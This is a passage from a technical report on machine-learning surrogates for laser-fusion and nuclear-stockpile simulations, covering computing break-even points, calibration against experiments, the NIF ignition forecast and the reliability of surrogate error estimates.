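Huang and Stuart point to a safer arrangement, in which the network supplies a first guess and a standard solver refines it to the required accuracy. A bad guess then makes the calculation take longer but doesn't make the answer wrong, provided the solver still converges. This seems the easiest use of a network to defend for high-consequence work, although it gives up most of the speedup.

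### What Livermore's emulator saves

Shachar and colleagues give figures for the computing time a full surrogate for laser fusion needs. A typical model with five inputs needs about 3,000 simulation runs for training, each taking around five minutes. Training then takes an hour on four processors, and each query to the surrogate takes around two microseconds.

The training runs take 250 hours (15,000 minutes), and training the surrogate takes another hour, for a total of 251 hours. Each query then saves about five minutes, so the surrogate makes up that time after roughly 3,012 queries. For simplicity, this calculation treats an hour on one machine as equal to an hour on any other.

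| Queries | Code alone | Surrogate, including training | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 251 hours | 0.33 times |
| 10,000 | 833 hours | 251 hours | 3.3 times |
| 100,000 | 8,333 hours | 251 hours | 33 times |
| 1,000,000 | 83,333 hours (9.5 years) | about 251 hours | about 330 times |

A laboratory would run many simulations in parallel. With 100 at a time, it would finish the training runs in two and a half hours and a million ordinary runs in about five weeks, and the ratios would barely change.

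Five minutes divided by two microseconds is 150 million, far more than any gain in the table. The two-microsecond figure is doubtful. Jekel and colleagues give query times of "a couple milliseconds" in general, 0.002 milliseconds (two microseconds) on a graphics processor for the two gases, and 0.2 seconds on a laptop for a larger problem. The layer sizes in their paper imply that one query for the two gases takes about 24 billion multiplications and as many additions. Doing that in two microseconds would require roughly 60 times the peak speed AMD quotes for the processor they used. Perhaps the timer stopped before the processor had finished.

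The error has little effect on the overall gain, because the training runs take up nearly all the computing time. A million queries take two seconds at two microseconds each, 33 minutes at two milliseconds, and 56 hours at 0.2 seconds. Even in the slowest case, the gain falls only from about 330 to about 270.

A surrogate of this laser-fusion code that reached the 2023 strategy's upper figure of a thousandfold speed-up would take 0.3 seconds per query. By the same arithmetic, which includes training time, it would speed up a study of a million queries about 250 times and a study of 10,000 queries a little over three times. It would save no time on a single study of 3,000 runs, which is enough to put a limit on a rare failure. A surrogate is worth training when people reuse it, for instance to repeat such a study at many temperatures and ages or to search through thousands of designs.

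### Comparing with an equally rough simulation

All these figures compare the surrogate with the full code. A better comparison is often with the same code run on a coarser grid, which, like the surrogate, gives a less accurate answer in less time.

McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair test. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be an efficient one for the problem. They collected 76 papers, published up to April 2023, in which machine learning was supposed to solve a fluid equation faster than a standard method. In 60 of them (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule.

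They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, which did better than machine learning in seven. A thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, and another speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. These ten comparisons came mostly from well-known papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so they don't show how often results would reverse in general. There were also signs that researchers leave failures unpublished. In a random sample of abstracts that reported results, 95% mentioned only good ones.

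The 79% figure may not apply to the weapons laboratories, because McGreivy and Hakim looked only at fluid equations and excluded surrogates that predict summary quantities. The rule about comparing methods at equal accuracy still applies. Ahrens and colleagues compared somewhat less accurate surrogates with direct simulation, so a coarser simulation might have achieved part of the same speed-up. Jekel and colleagues likewise compared Professor with a full simulation, although a coarser grid would also have blurred the fine mixing. The Department of Energy's June 2025 web page *AI* describes surrogates as "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations but gives no number.

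With an equally accurate coarse run as the yardstick, the break-even point is

N = B / (C − q)

B is the total computing time for generating the training data and training the surrogate, C is the time for one coarse run, and q is the time for one surrogate query. If a coarse version of the laser-fusion code were as accurate as Professor and took 30 seconds, the break-even point would rise from about 3,000 queries to about 30,000. If C is no larger than q, the surrogate never saves computing time.

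Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and tried to improve the tests. Brandstetter (2024), in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, still thought the approach promising but called for harder benchmark problems. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, responded to the same weaknesses with a shared set of tests.

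*Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula above to eight networks. On simple flows in a periodic box, where an ordinary simulation takes a fraction of a second, the networks often needed hundreds of thousands of queries to break even. On a harder flow around several obstacles, they typically needed only a few thousand. There is little scope to speed up the ordinary simulation of the harder flow by using a coarser grid, since its error rises steeply when the grid is made just coarse enough to save 10% of the time.

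Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, trained a network to predict fluid flow through porous rock. For errors below 1%, the network needed more than 30,000 queries to break even with the standard solver, and about 900,000 on a finer grid. The training data limited the network's accuracy, so the finer grid made it slower without making it more accurate. The standard solver could match that accuracy on a coarse grid.

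The two results are consistent if a surrogate's value depends on whether a coarse simulation would be accurate enough. If it would, a surrogate is hard to justify. The case for a surrogate is much stronger when a coarse grid spoils the answer, as it may for an implosion with thin layers and sharp boundaries. But Zhang, Marwah and colleagues also found that the networks' errors grew as the problems got harder, and they tested no flows dominated by shocks. Surrogates could therefore save the most computing time in the conditions most like weapons physics, but their accuracy is also least certain there.

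Surrogates can lose their speed advantage when high accuracy is needed. Huang and Stuart compared neural networks with standard solvers, deliberately leaving out the computing needed for training and counting only what each new answer required. The networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the standard solvers did better at high accuracy in all three tests. For flow through rock, going from 1,000 to 8,000 training runs cut the network's error only from 0.92% to 0.49%. At that rate, halving the error takes about ten times as many runs. In the same test, the network did more arithmetic than the standard solver but was faster because its operations suit modern processors.

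Huang, Wang and their colleagues also re-examined the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, one of the most widely used networks for such problems. In the paper's main application, each query was 440 times faster than with the standard method, but the whole job was only about 1.5 times faster once they included the time for producing the data and training the network.

### Physics foundation models

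Training runs account for most of the cost, so the obvious way to save money is to use fewer of them. A physics foundation model is a network first trained on simulations of many different systems, such as turbulent fluids, magnetised gases and chemical reactions. Users then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of runs from their own problem. They hope that some of what it has learned about waves, flows and boundaries carries over.

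Results are good on the standard collections of test problems. In *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains*, de Carvalho and Malossi (2025) tested their model on 12 datasets. It was the most accurate on six, and its average error was 46% lower than that of earlier networks. However, a user with a new problem needs to know how the model performs on physics outside its training data, and *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) describes such tests as still limited.

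Los Alamos has been working on these models since at least 2024. In a talk that December, *Artificial Intelligence for Mission*, Lawrence (2024) described prototypes and a new collaboration with the chip company NVIDIA to fine-tune a model for laser fusion. The results the laboratory has published since then support different conclusions.

Rautela and colleagues took a Los Alamos model called MORPH, whose initial training included no fusion physics, and fine-tuned it on an open set of 10,000 laser-fusion simulations to infer the simulations' inputs from X-ray images and 15 other outputs. It accounted for between 97.5% and 99.5% of the variation in three of the five inputs. The researchers left out the other two because the outputs contained too little information about them. MORPH did better than an identical network trained from scratch, so the earlier training helped. All the data came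 from a simplified one-dimensional model, so the test gives little evidence of how MORPH would perform on real experiments.

Surrogate models did worse on a harder problem in *Application of PDE emulators for a multi-material, multi-physics simulation problem* (Oyen, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which used simulations of six materials, some in thin layers, that deform rapidly. Each run took 45 minutes on 224 processor cores, and the full training set had 3,850 runs, or about 120 days of computing on that hardware. Several foundation models failed. One stopped changing its prediction after a few time steps, and in others the thin layers sometimes disappeared. The best results came from a diffusion model trained from scratch, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture of the next moment. It got the shapes largely right but tended to put them slightly in the wrong place or at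 the wrong time, and its errors grew as the simulation went on.

The comparison was uneven because the diffusion model learned from all 3,850 runs, while the foundation models had only 38 each. One of them, SPUS, still made reasonable predictions after some redesign, even though its 38 runs took little more than a day of computing. Oyen and colleagues show that current foundation models need a lot of engineering before they can be used on a problem like this. To find out whether the earlier training is worthwhile, they would need to give both kinds of model the same number of runs.

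Zhang, Marwah and colleagues came closer to an equal test by giving every network the same budget for data and training. Several foundation models had the lowest errors on the flow around obstacles, but at the largest budget, the network that used its budget most efficiently was one trained from scratch. The efficiency calculation excluded the foundation models' original training, on the grounds that many users benefit from it. That is reasonable for a public model, but a model that a weapons laboratory trained on its own classified simulations would have far fewer users.

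## Correcting simulations with a handful of experiments

A surrogate trained only on simulations repeats the errors of its physics code, and those errors have been large in laser fusion. *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* reports that researchers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) ran more than 120 ignition experiments over eight years without achieving ignition, and that neutron output fell well below expectations. Each fusion reaction between the two heavy forms of hydrogen in the capsule releases one neutron, so the neutron count gives the energy produced.

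The codes go wrong partly because they simplify. At NIF, lasers heat the inside of a small cylinder called a hohlraum, which fills with X-rays that crush the capsule. Livermore's most detailed simulations cover only the capsule, and many model a three-dimensional implosion in only one or two dimensions. Researchers can run tens of thousands of such simulations, but *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) reports a wait of weeks between real shots. They therefore need a way to correct a large, biased set of simulations with a few dozen measurements.

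### Bayesian calibration and the discrepancy term

The standard statistical method dates from 2001, when Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed treating every measurement as the sum of three parts:

z = y(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is the measurement, and y is the code's output, which depends on x and θ. Experimenters choose the conditions x, such as the laser energy. The inputs θ, such as how strongly a material absorbs X-rays, have fixed true values that nobody knows exactly. The discrepancy δ is the error that remains in the code's output even with the best possible θ, and ε is measurement noise.

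The analyst first writes down what is plausible for each part before seeing the data. For θ this might be a range from earlier experiments. For δ it is usually a Gaussian process centred on zero, which amounts to assuming that the code's error changes smoothly as conditions change. Bayes' rule then gives each combination of θ and δ a probability according to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the measurements:

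p(θ, δ | z) ∝ p(z | θ, δ) p(θ) p(δ)

Exploring the combinations takes far too many code runs, so the analyst normally replaces y with a surrogate. To predict a new experiment, the analyst adds the likely values of δ to the likely outputs of the code.

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that if the analyst leaves δ out, calibration adjusts θ to make up for missing physics and usually gets θ wrong. O'Hagan's slides, *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), illustrate this with a model that treats a simple machine's output as proportional to its input. To use invented numbers, suppose the code predicts an output of θx and the true θ is 1, but the real machine also loses 0.05x² to friction, which the code omits. Perfect measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 give 0.95, 1.80 and 2.55. The best-fitting θ without a discrepancy term is 0.87, and more measurements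 in the same range would only make the analyst surer of roughly that wrong value.

Adding δ removes the false certainty about θ but doesn't identify its right value. A θ of 1 with a δ of −0.05x² fits the data perfectly, and so does a θ of 0.9 with a δ of 0.1x − 0.05x². Any other θ can fit equally well because δ can make up the difference, so the preference for one value over another comes only from the analyst's prior assumptions.

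| Version | Prediction at x = 2.5 | Prediction at x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.87, no discrepancy term | 2.18 | 6.97 |
| θ = 0.9, with discrepancy | 2.19 | 7.20 |
| θ = 1, with discrepancy | 2.19 | 8.00 |
| Real machine | 2.19 | 4.80 |

Between the measurements, all three versions are almost exactly right. At x = 8 they are all much too high, because a Gaussian process centred on zero returns to zero far from the data and leaves the code uncorrected. The version with the correct θ does worst. Its error bar might also be too small to reveal the error, because the analyst would estimate the typical size of δ from the measured range, where δ never exceeded 0.45.

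Statisticians have found the same pattern more generally. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) describe the method as unstable for finding θ but more robust for predicting the physical response. In *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), from Sandia and Los Alamos, similarly argue that calibration with a discrepancy term works well for interpolation but poorly for finding the true inputs, unless analysts add further assumptions.

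The assumptions have to come from physics. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that the estimate of θ stays biased unless analysts know the form of the discrepancy in advance, as *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) recounts. In the example, knowing that friction always reduces the output and grows with effort would help a great deal. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) supports this with a test on simulated data, in which the program recovered the physical inputs reliably when given the true discrepancy. It still could not determine the settings for the discrepancy's size and smoothness, and in ordinary use a larger discrepancy and noisier measurements could fit the data almost equally well. Measuring several outputs, or the same output under several conditions, also helps, because a wrong input and a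 missing process rarely distort all of them in the same way.

Weapons scientists face this problem with the knobs they adjust to match old nuclear tests. If they only want to predict how a design between two tested ones would behave, it may not matter much that a knob compensates for missing physics. It matters when they treat the fitted value as a real property of a material and use it for a different design.

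### Retraining part of a neural network

Transfer learning makes the correction without an explicit discrepancy term. Researchers train a neural network on a large set of simulations, then freeze its early layers and retrain the last one or two on real experiments. The method comes from image recognition, where early layers detect edges and simple shapes common to all pictures, and later layers handle the details of particular objects. Fusion researchers hope that the frozen layers hold physics that the simulation code gets broadly right.

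Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2018), in *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments*, tried correcting simulations with data from 23 shots at the Omega laser in Rochester, New York. They ran 30,000 one-dimensional simulations, varying nine inputs that described the laser pulse and the capsule. Each simulation took about ten minutes. They trained five networks on the results and retrained the last two layers of each on the shots, using the five quantities measured in every shot. For most shots, retraining changed the predicted neutron yield by more than a factor of ten.

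In most of their tests, Humbird and her colleagues held out a random tenth of the shots. In their most realistic test, they retrained on the 19 oldest shots and predicted the four newest with good accuracy. The new shots were a little outside the range of the old ones but well within the range of the simulations.

Based on the layer sizes listed for one network, the retrained part has roughly 500 weights that affect the five measured quantities, but 20 shots supply only 100 measurements, too few to determine the weights on their own. The network's predictions stay sensible because retraining starts from the simulation's answer and moves away from it in small steps. Where there is no experimental data, the predictions therefore still come largely from the simulation.

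They also tried an intermediate step, first retraining the networks on 23 more detailed simulations that took about ten hours each. This brought no significant benefit, because the detailed simulations were no closer to the experiments than the simple ones.

Correcting simulations was harder at NIF because its shots vary in so many ways that researchers could rarely find more than a dozen within a space of ten design inputs. In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021) therefore corrected the simulation's outputs instead of linking design inputs to results. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of numbers into a smaller set and then reconstructs the original. They trained it on 160,000 simulations to compress seven measurable quantities into five numbers, then retrained its last two layers so that it converted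 a simulation's seven outputs into the experiment's.

They had 47 shots from three years of experiments and kept the seven most recent out of training. After they retrained on 20 of the others, the average errors on those seven were as follows.

| Quantity | Simulation alone | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak fusion | 9% | 4% |
| Duration of fusion | 50% | 14% |
| Main neutron yield (logarithm) | 73% | 3% |
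| Main ion temperature | 200% | 7% |
| Secondary neutron yield (logarithm) | 87% | 7% |
| Secondary ion temperature | 300% | 7% |
| Share of neutrons scattered by the fuel | 14% | 8% |

Overall, the paper reports that average error fell from 110% to less than 7%. The improvement is real, but the starting point was easy to beat because, to save computing time, the researchers predicted each shot with a one-dimensional simulation of the hohlraum and none of the usual adjustments. They expected a two-dimensional simulation to be more accurate. The small yield errors are also easy to misread, because they are errors in the logarithm of the yield. For a shot that releases 10¹⁶ neutrons, a 3% error in the base-10 logarithm is 0.48, or a factor of three in the yield, unless the researchers rescaled the logarithm first.

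The errors stopped falling after 15 to 20 shots. Humbird and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's small size and partly to the similarity of the shots.

Humbird and Peterson (2022), in *Transfer learning driven design optimization for inertial confinement fusion*, compared retraining with the traditional practice of adjusting a few multipliers on the X-ray drive. Real shots were too scarce for a fair comparison, so they created synthetic ones by randomly distorting the results of a simulation and adding 5% noise. They then used each method to search for the design with the highest yield. When the distortion only rescaled the inputs, adjusting the multipliers worked better for about the first six shots, and retraining worked better after that. When the distortion was more complicated, adjusting the multipliers levelled off at about 70% of the best possible yield, while retraining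 reached 90% within 20 shots. A network trained only on the synthetic shots, without earlier training on simulations, reached 85%.

The multipliers had no discrepancy term, so this was not a test against Kennedy and O'Hagan's full method. Retraining also does not avoid the problem in the simple-machine example. Humbird and Peterson wrote that neither of their methods extrapolates reliably, and they let each new design move only a limited distance from the best one so far.

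### The ignition forecast

On 5 December 2022, NIF delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser energy to a target, which released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. It was the first laser-fusion experiment to reach ignition, defined here as releasing more fusion energy than the laser delivered. A Livermore team had forecast the result with a method it calls cognitive simulation. Brian Spears, Kelli Humbird and their colleagues described the forecast in *Science* in August 2025. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023), presented at a workshop in Vienna, had already set out the steps.

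The data came from an earlier near miss, a shot in August 2021 that produced 1.35 MJ from about 1.9 MJ of laser energy. The laboratory repeated the shot several times with the same design, but the results varied widely because the capsule's defects and the laser's delivery differ from shot to shot. These repeats were valuable to the forecasters because they showed how much a shot's result depends on chance.

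The team ran about 30,000 two-dimensional simulations of the capsule with Livermore's HYDRA code. They varied eight inputs representing things that can go wrong, including a lopsided implosion, badly timed shocks and capsule material mixing into the fuel. They then trained a neural network on the simulations to serve as a surrogate for HYDRA.

For each real shot, they then used Bayesian inference to look for the combinations of faults that would reproduce the measured neutron yield, temperature, shape and timing. This took about a million evaluations, which is why they needed the surrogate. They combined the results from all the shots into one statistical description of how the faults vary from shot to shot.

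The team next had to apply those faults to the new design, which had a thicker capsule shell and 8% more laser energy. Training a new surrogate would have required another 30,000 simulations, and the team might have as little as two weeks before a shot. Instead, they ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and used transfer learning to adapt the old surrogate. This retraining used only simulations, so the experimental data came in only through the faults.

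Finally, they drew many random sets of faults from the statistical description and ran each through the adapted surrogate. They took the fraction of cases in which the fusion energy exceeded the laser energy as the probability of ignition. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reported that the whole analysis took more than 30 million processor hours, or about 3,400 years on a single processor.

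The forecast assumes that the new design would suffer the same faults as the old one, in the same proportions. It also relies on very few shots; a diagram in the Vienna talk lists four. Describing how eight faults vary together takes up to 44 numbers (eight averages, eight variances and 28 covariances), but four shots with seven measurements each provide only 28. Expert judgement had to supply the rest, and a talk abstract by Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues (2023), *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, lists "expert priors" among the ingredients.

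### Which probability came first

The *Science* paper gives the December 2022 shot a 74% probability of ignition. The forecast that the team made beforehand was about 50%.

The best record of the prediction is Livermore's article *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. The team finished the analysis in late November 2022 and showed its graphs to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. They estimated a 50.2% probability of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the August 2021 design. Other accounts agree. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, from December 2022, reports that the team had found a net gain of energy likely. The abstract of a later talk, Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, gives a probability of around 50% a week before the shot.

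The higher figure almost certainly comes from later work. Humbird told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised its result from 50% to 70%. Gizmodo calls this an increase in accuracy, but the numbers make more sense as the probability of ignition before and after the changes. A Livermore news item from August 2025 describes the *Science* paper as a successful prediction made days ahead of the shot, but the prediction made days ahead was the 50% figure.

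The probabilities moved in other ways too. In Vienna a year after the shot, Kustowski and colleagues gave 48% for the new design and only 7% for the old one. The new design is therefore about three times as likely to ignite as the old one in one version and seven times in the other. (The number 0.74 also appears in the Vienna slides, but it belongs to a different design that nobody had tested at the time.)

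It is reasonable to improve a model after an experiment, and the changes may well have made it better. But the researchers knew by then that the shot had worked, and anyone in that position would find it hard to be as keen on a change that lowered the probability as on one that raised it. The 74% shows that the improved model is consistent with the result, but unlike the 50%, it was not at risk of being wrong.

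### What one success can show

One shot is weak evidence for a 50% forecast of a yes-or-no event, because success and failure support the forecast equally. If the shot had failed, the team could also have said that the result was consistent with its forecast.

The forecast looks better when compared with the alternatives. Success was 2.9 times as likely under the forecast as it would have been if the new design had only the old design's 17.3% chance, or 7 times as likely with the figures from Vienna. This is useful evidence for the forecast, though well short of proof. Some outsiders' expectations were much lower. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022), from five months before the shot, put current estimates of the laser energy needed for ignition at about 5 to 10 MJ, after earlier estimates had repeatedly risen. But a simple optimist would also have predicted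 well, because the first shot with the more powerful laser, that September, had already produced more than 1 MJ.

One success is only weak evidence that 74% was a better estimate than 50%, favouring it by 1.5 to 1. If the true chance were 74%, NIF would need roughly 25 shots of the same design, on average, before the results favoured 74% over 50% by 20 to 1. According to Humbird, NIF makes a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, spread over several designs.

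The team also predicted how much energy the shot would release, which is a harder test than predicting yes or no. Livermore's article gives a projected yield of two to three times the 2021 record, or 2.7 to 4.1 MJ, and the actual yield was 3.15 MJ. According to Spears, this was also towards the upper end of the region that the model gave a 50% chance of containing the yield. The result is encouraging, but a forecast with very wide error bars could also have included it. Researchers need to compare many forecasts with results to tell whether the error bars are the right width. About half the shots should land inside the 50% region, and if nearly all of them do, the region is too wide.

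### How the later shots compared

Humbird said soon after the shot that one good prediction doesn't validate a model, and the team planned to repeat the exercise throughout 2023. By that November, Kustowski and colleagues reported in a talk that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design had "validated the predictions", and plotted those shots against the model's 50% region. The talk's abstract, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), contains the more modest claim that the later shots "begin to form a validation set". Neither the talk nor the abstract includes a score for the forecasts, such as the share of results inside the 50% region, and it isn't clear which predictions the team had fixed before each shot.

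Results have continued to vary widely. Livermore's annual report for 2025 describes a design that produced 5 MJ, 2.4 times the energy put in. A repeat shot in April did notably better, beating the previous record of 5.2 MJ. The report credits a higher-quality target and better laser delivery, which fits the forecasters' idea that small faults determine how well a shot does.

A single result can rarely disprove such a model because its predictions cover a wide range. For one untested design, Kustowski and colleagues predicted an 83% chance of ignition, and the middle half of their predicted yields ran from 2.8 to 7.3 MJ, leaving a 50% chance of a result outside that range. When they assumed less variation between shots, the chance of ignition rose to 93% and the range rose to 6.0 to 9.9 MJ. Making targets more consistently could therefore help as much as a better design.

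### Laser fusion as a test case for stewardship

Laser fusion is a good place to try these methods because it closely resembles stewardship. In both, scientists use large codes that combine many kinds of physics to predict how matter behaves at extreme temperatures and pressures. The codes are biased, full experiments are scarce, and small imperfections can have large effects near the point where performance drops sharply. The ignition team had to predict how an altered design would perform from a few results with its predecessor, which is much like certifying a modified warhead. Spears told Livermore's magazine in 2024 that the laboratory was already applying cognitive simulation to stewardship, but gave no details. Ignition shots also help the weapons programme directly, because their intense burst of neutrons lets scientists test whether components and materials would survive in a nuclear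 conflict.

Fusion researchers can test a forecast within weeks by firing the laser, then use the result to correct the model. If the new design had a fault that the old one never had, the shot would have exposed it, even if nobody had thought to include it in the simulations. Weapons scientists can check parts of a prediction with subcritical and other experiments, but they cannot explode the altered warhead to test the prediction as a whole.

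They can still withhold the results of some old nuclear tests from a model and use it to predict them, as Humbird and colleagues did with the newest shots at Omega and NIF. This is worth doing, but it is a weaker check. The people who build the codes have known the results for more than 30 years and have tuned the codes to some of them. The tests were also of old designs, so they cannot show how large the discrepancy is for a new one. And the United States rarely tested the same design often enough to measure its shot-to-shot variation, as the fusion team could by repeating the August 2021 shot.

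The two fields also need different probabilities of success. Fusion researchers were thrilled by even odds, since they could try again after a failure. A certified warhead has to work with a wide margin, so the rare failures matter most, and these are the hardest to check. To show with 95% confidence that a design works at least 99% of the time, a laboratory would need about 300 shots in a row without a failure. Even NIF, at a couple of dozen attempts a year, would take more than 12 years to fire them.

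## When a surrogate's error estimate can be trusted

Any surrogate that contributes to certification needs a believable estimate of its error, because that estimate becomes part of U, the total uncertainty in the M/U ratio. If the estimate is too small, the ratio comes out too high, and no full test will reveal the mistake.

### Checking a model that has no equations

Engineers verify a physics code by checking that it solves its equations correctly, for instance on problems with known exact answers. They validate it by comparing its predictions with experiments not used to fit it. In a credibility assessment, they judge whether the combined evidence is good enough for a particular decision.

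Sandia's scheme for such assessments, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, dates from 2007 and doesn't suit machine learning very well. Oldfield (2023), in *Scientific ML for National Security*, pointed out that a learned model does not start with equations, so there are none to verify. *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*, in Sandia News, explains that scientists derive a physics code from theory and use data only to calibrate or validate it, whereas a learned model depends on data from the start. Under Sandia's adapted scheme, assessors therefore check first whether the training data represent the cases the model will be used on, and then whether the model preserves known physical behaviour and whether its users can find out why it gave a particular answer.

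A surrogate is easier to check than most learned models, because its builders can compare it with the original code on as many cases as they have the computing time to run. But this comparison doesn't measure how far the code itself departs from reality, and a surrogate's stated error usually leaves that out too. For example, *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes an ensemble of five networks that predicts how fast the plasma in a magnetic fusion device becomes unstable. Its error bars do not include errors in the physics model that the networks imitate.

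### What each method guarantees

A Gaussian process gives correct error bars, even outside the training range, if variations in the true output have the typical size and smoothness that the process assumes. Otherwise, the error bars may be wrong. To predict whole fields, engineers often attach a Gaussian process to the end of a neural network and measure the distance between inputs using the network's learned features. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) warns that the network may give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, which keeps the variance low.

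An ensemble consists of several copies of a network trained from different random starting weights, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. This estimate comes with no guarantee, but it works to the extent that the copies make different mistakes.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Its error bars are correct if the assumptions about the weights and the noise are correct, much as with a Gaussian process. The exact calculation is impractical for networks with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, a popular approximation, they run the same network many times, randomly switching off parts of it on each pass, and measure the spread of its predictions. Because this is an approximation, the error bars can be wrong even if the assumptions are correct. The method also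 doesn't compare a new input with the training data.

Conformal prediction offers a real guarantee under a different assumption. Analysts set aside n cases that the surrogate has not seen, calculate its error on each, and sort the errors by size. They then put a band around every new prediction, as wide on each side as the k-th smallest error, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

and α is the share of misses they are willing to accept. With 99 cases and a 90% target, they use the 90th smallest error. The band then contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α, however bad the surrogate is.

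The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases (Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier, *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, 2026). That is, shuffling all the cases together would make no statistical difference. The method works well when this condition holds. In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), for example, bands with a 90% target and 200 calibration cases contained 89.11% of the true values.

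Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. A band can contain the true value 90% of the time overall and still miss it nearly every time in one small region, such as the edge of a cliff. Calibration for a 99% target also requires at least 99 cases, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the band has to be infinitely wide. A laboratory would struggle to find 99 nuclear tests that are exchangeable with one another, let alone with an altered warhead.

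### Four curves that agree

Suppose a code's output follows y = 10x − 0.1x³, but the analysts don't know this. They have four runs, at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gave 0, 9.9, 19.2 and 27.3. They build an ensemble of four quadratic curves, each passing through three of the four runs.

| x | True output | Four predictions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14.66 | 14.55 to 14.78 | 14.66 | 0.10 |
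| 6 | 38.4 | 44.4 to 50.4 | 47.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 50.4 to 72.0 | 60.4 | 9.3 |

Between the runs, two curves are slightly too high and two slightly too low, and their average is exactly right. Outside the range of the runs, all four are too high because a quadratic can't follow the cubic term that pulls the output down. At x = 10 the output has fallen to zero, but all four curves predict more than 50, and their average is wrong by 6.5 standard deviations.

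The spread grows almost a hundredfold between the first row and the last, so it could have warned the analysts that the predictions were becoming unreliable, but it would not have measured the size of the error. Even the warning depends on each curve having used a different set of runs. If the analysts had fitted all four curves to all four runs by least squares, they would have got the same curve four times, with a prediction of about 60 at x = 10 and no spread. Neural networks in an ensemble usually share all their training data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data.

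Something similar happened in a car-crash problem. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks on 85 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, varying only two thicknesses. The band of two standard deviations either side of their average prediction should have contained the simulated displacement about 95% of the time. On five held-out runs it did so 42% of the time, and between 5% and 67% on individual runs. Nine of the ten networks made nearly identical predictions, with the same error. The two worst results were for beams within the stated range of thicknesses, so networks can share an error even when they aren't extrapolating. The band did better on the other three runs largely because the tenth network had trained badly and its stray predictions widened the band.

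Monte Carlo dropout did much better in the same test. Its band contained the simulated result at every moment of all five runs, though its predictions had a larger average error, 4.5% against 2.9%. Dropout did worse than the ensemble when Tangsali and colleagues tried both on the air flow around cars. The uncorrected dropout bands contained the right value 51% of the time and the ensemble's 68%. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) reports that ensembles of one type of network captured their errors much more reliably than ensembles of another, whose members agreed too closely. Builders therefore have to measure the quality of the error bars on each new problem.

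### Why stewardship means extrapolating

A surrogate's measured error is valid only for cases like those in the test, and stewardship regularly involves cases unlike them. Every year the oldest parts in the stockpile become older than any that scientists have examined. New factories and methods make parts whose small flaws differ from those of the originals, often in batches too small to give good statistics. Altered designs create more cases unlike those tested.

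With many inputs, extrapolation is hard to avoid even when each input changes modestly. Oldfield's slides mention a laser-fusion design search with more than 30 parameters. If each of 30 inputs independently has a 5% chance of falling outside its training range, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Ageing is particularly awkward for conformal prediction, because the calibration cases always come from an earlier time than the prediction. Stiller and colleagues worked out what a steady drift does to the guarantee in a simple case, where the values at p grid points start out as independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The guaranteed coverage can fall by nearly as much as

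d = 2Φ(D√(p/2)) − 1

where D is the drift between calibration and prediction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a drift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, d is 0.18 with 10 grid points, 0.52 with 100, and practically 1 with 10,000. A 90% guarantee thus falls to about 72%, then 38%, then nothing. Actual coverage may hold up better than this, since the formula gives a worst case. Stiller and colleagues advise calibrating on a coarser grid, or only on the region of interest.

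Analysts can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. To do this, they need to know how much more or less likely each input is among the new cases than in the calibration set. Stiller and colleagues could calculate this exactly for linear equations with certain random starting conditions, but implosions are far from linear. The new inputs must also be of a kind that could have occurred in the calibration set, according to *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on this kind of weighting. Weighting therefore helps with inputs that were rare in the calibration set, but not with a material or shape that was absent from it.

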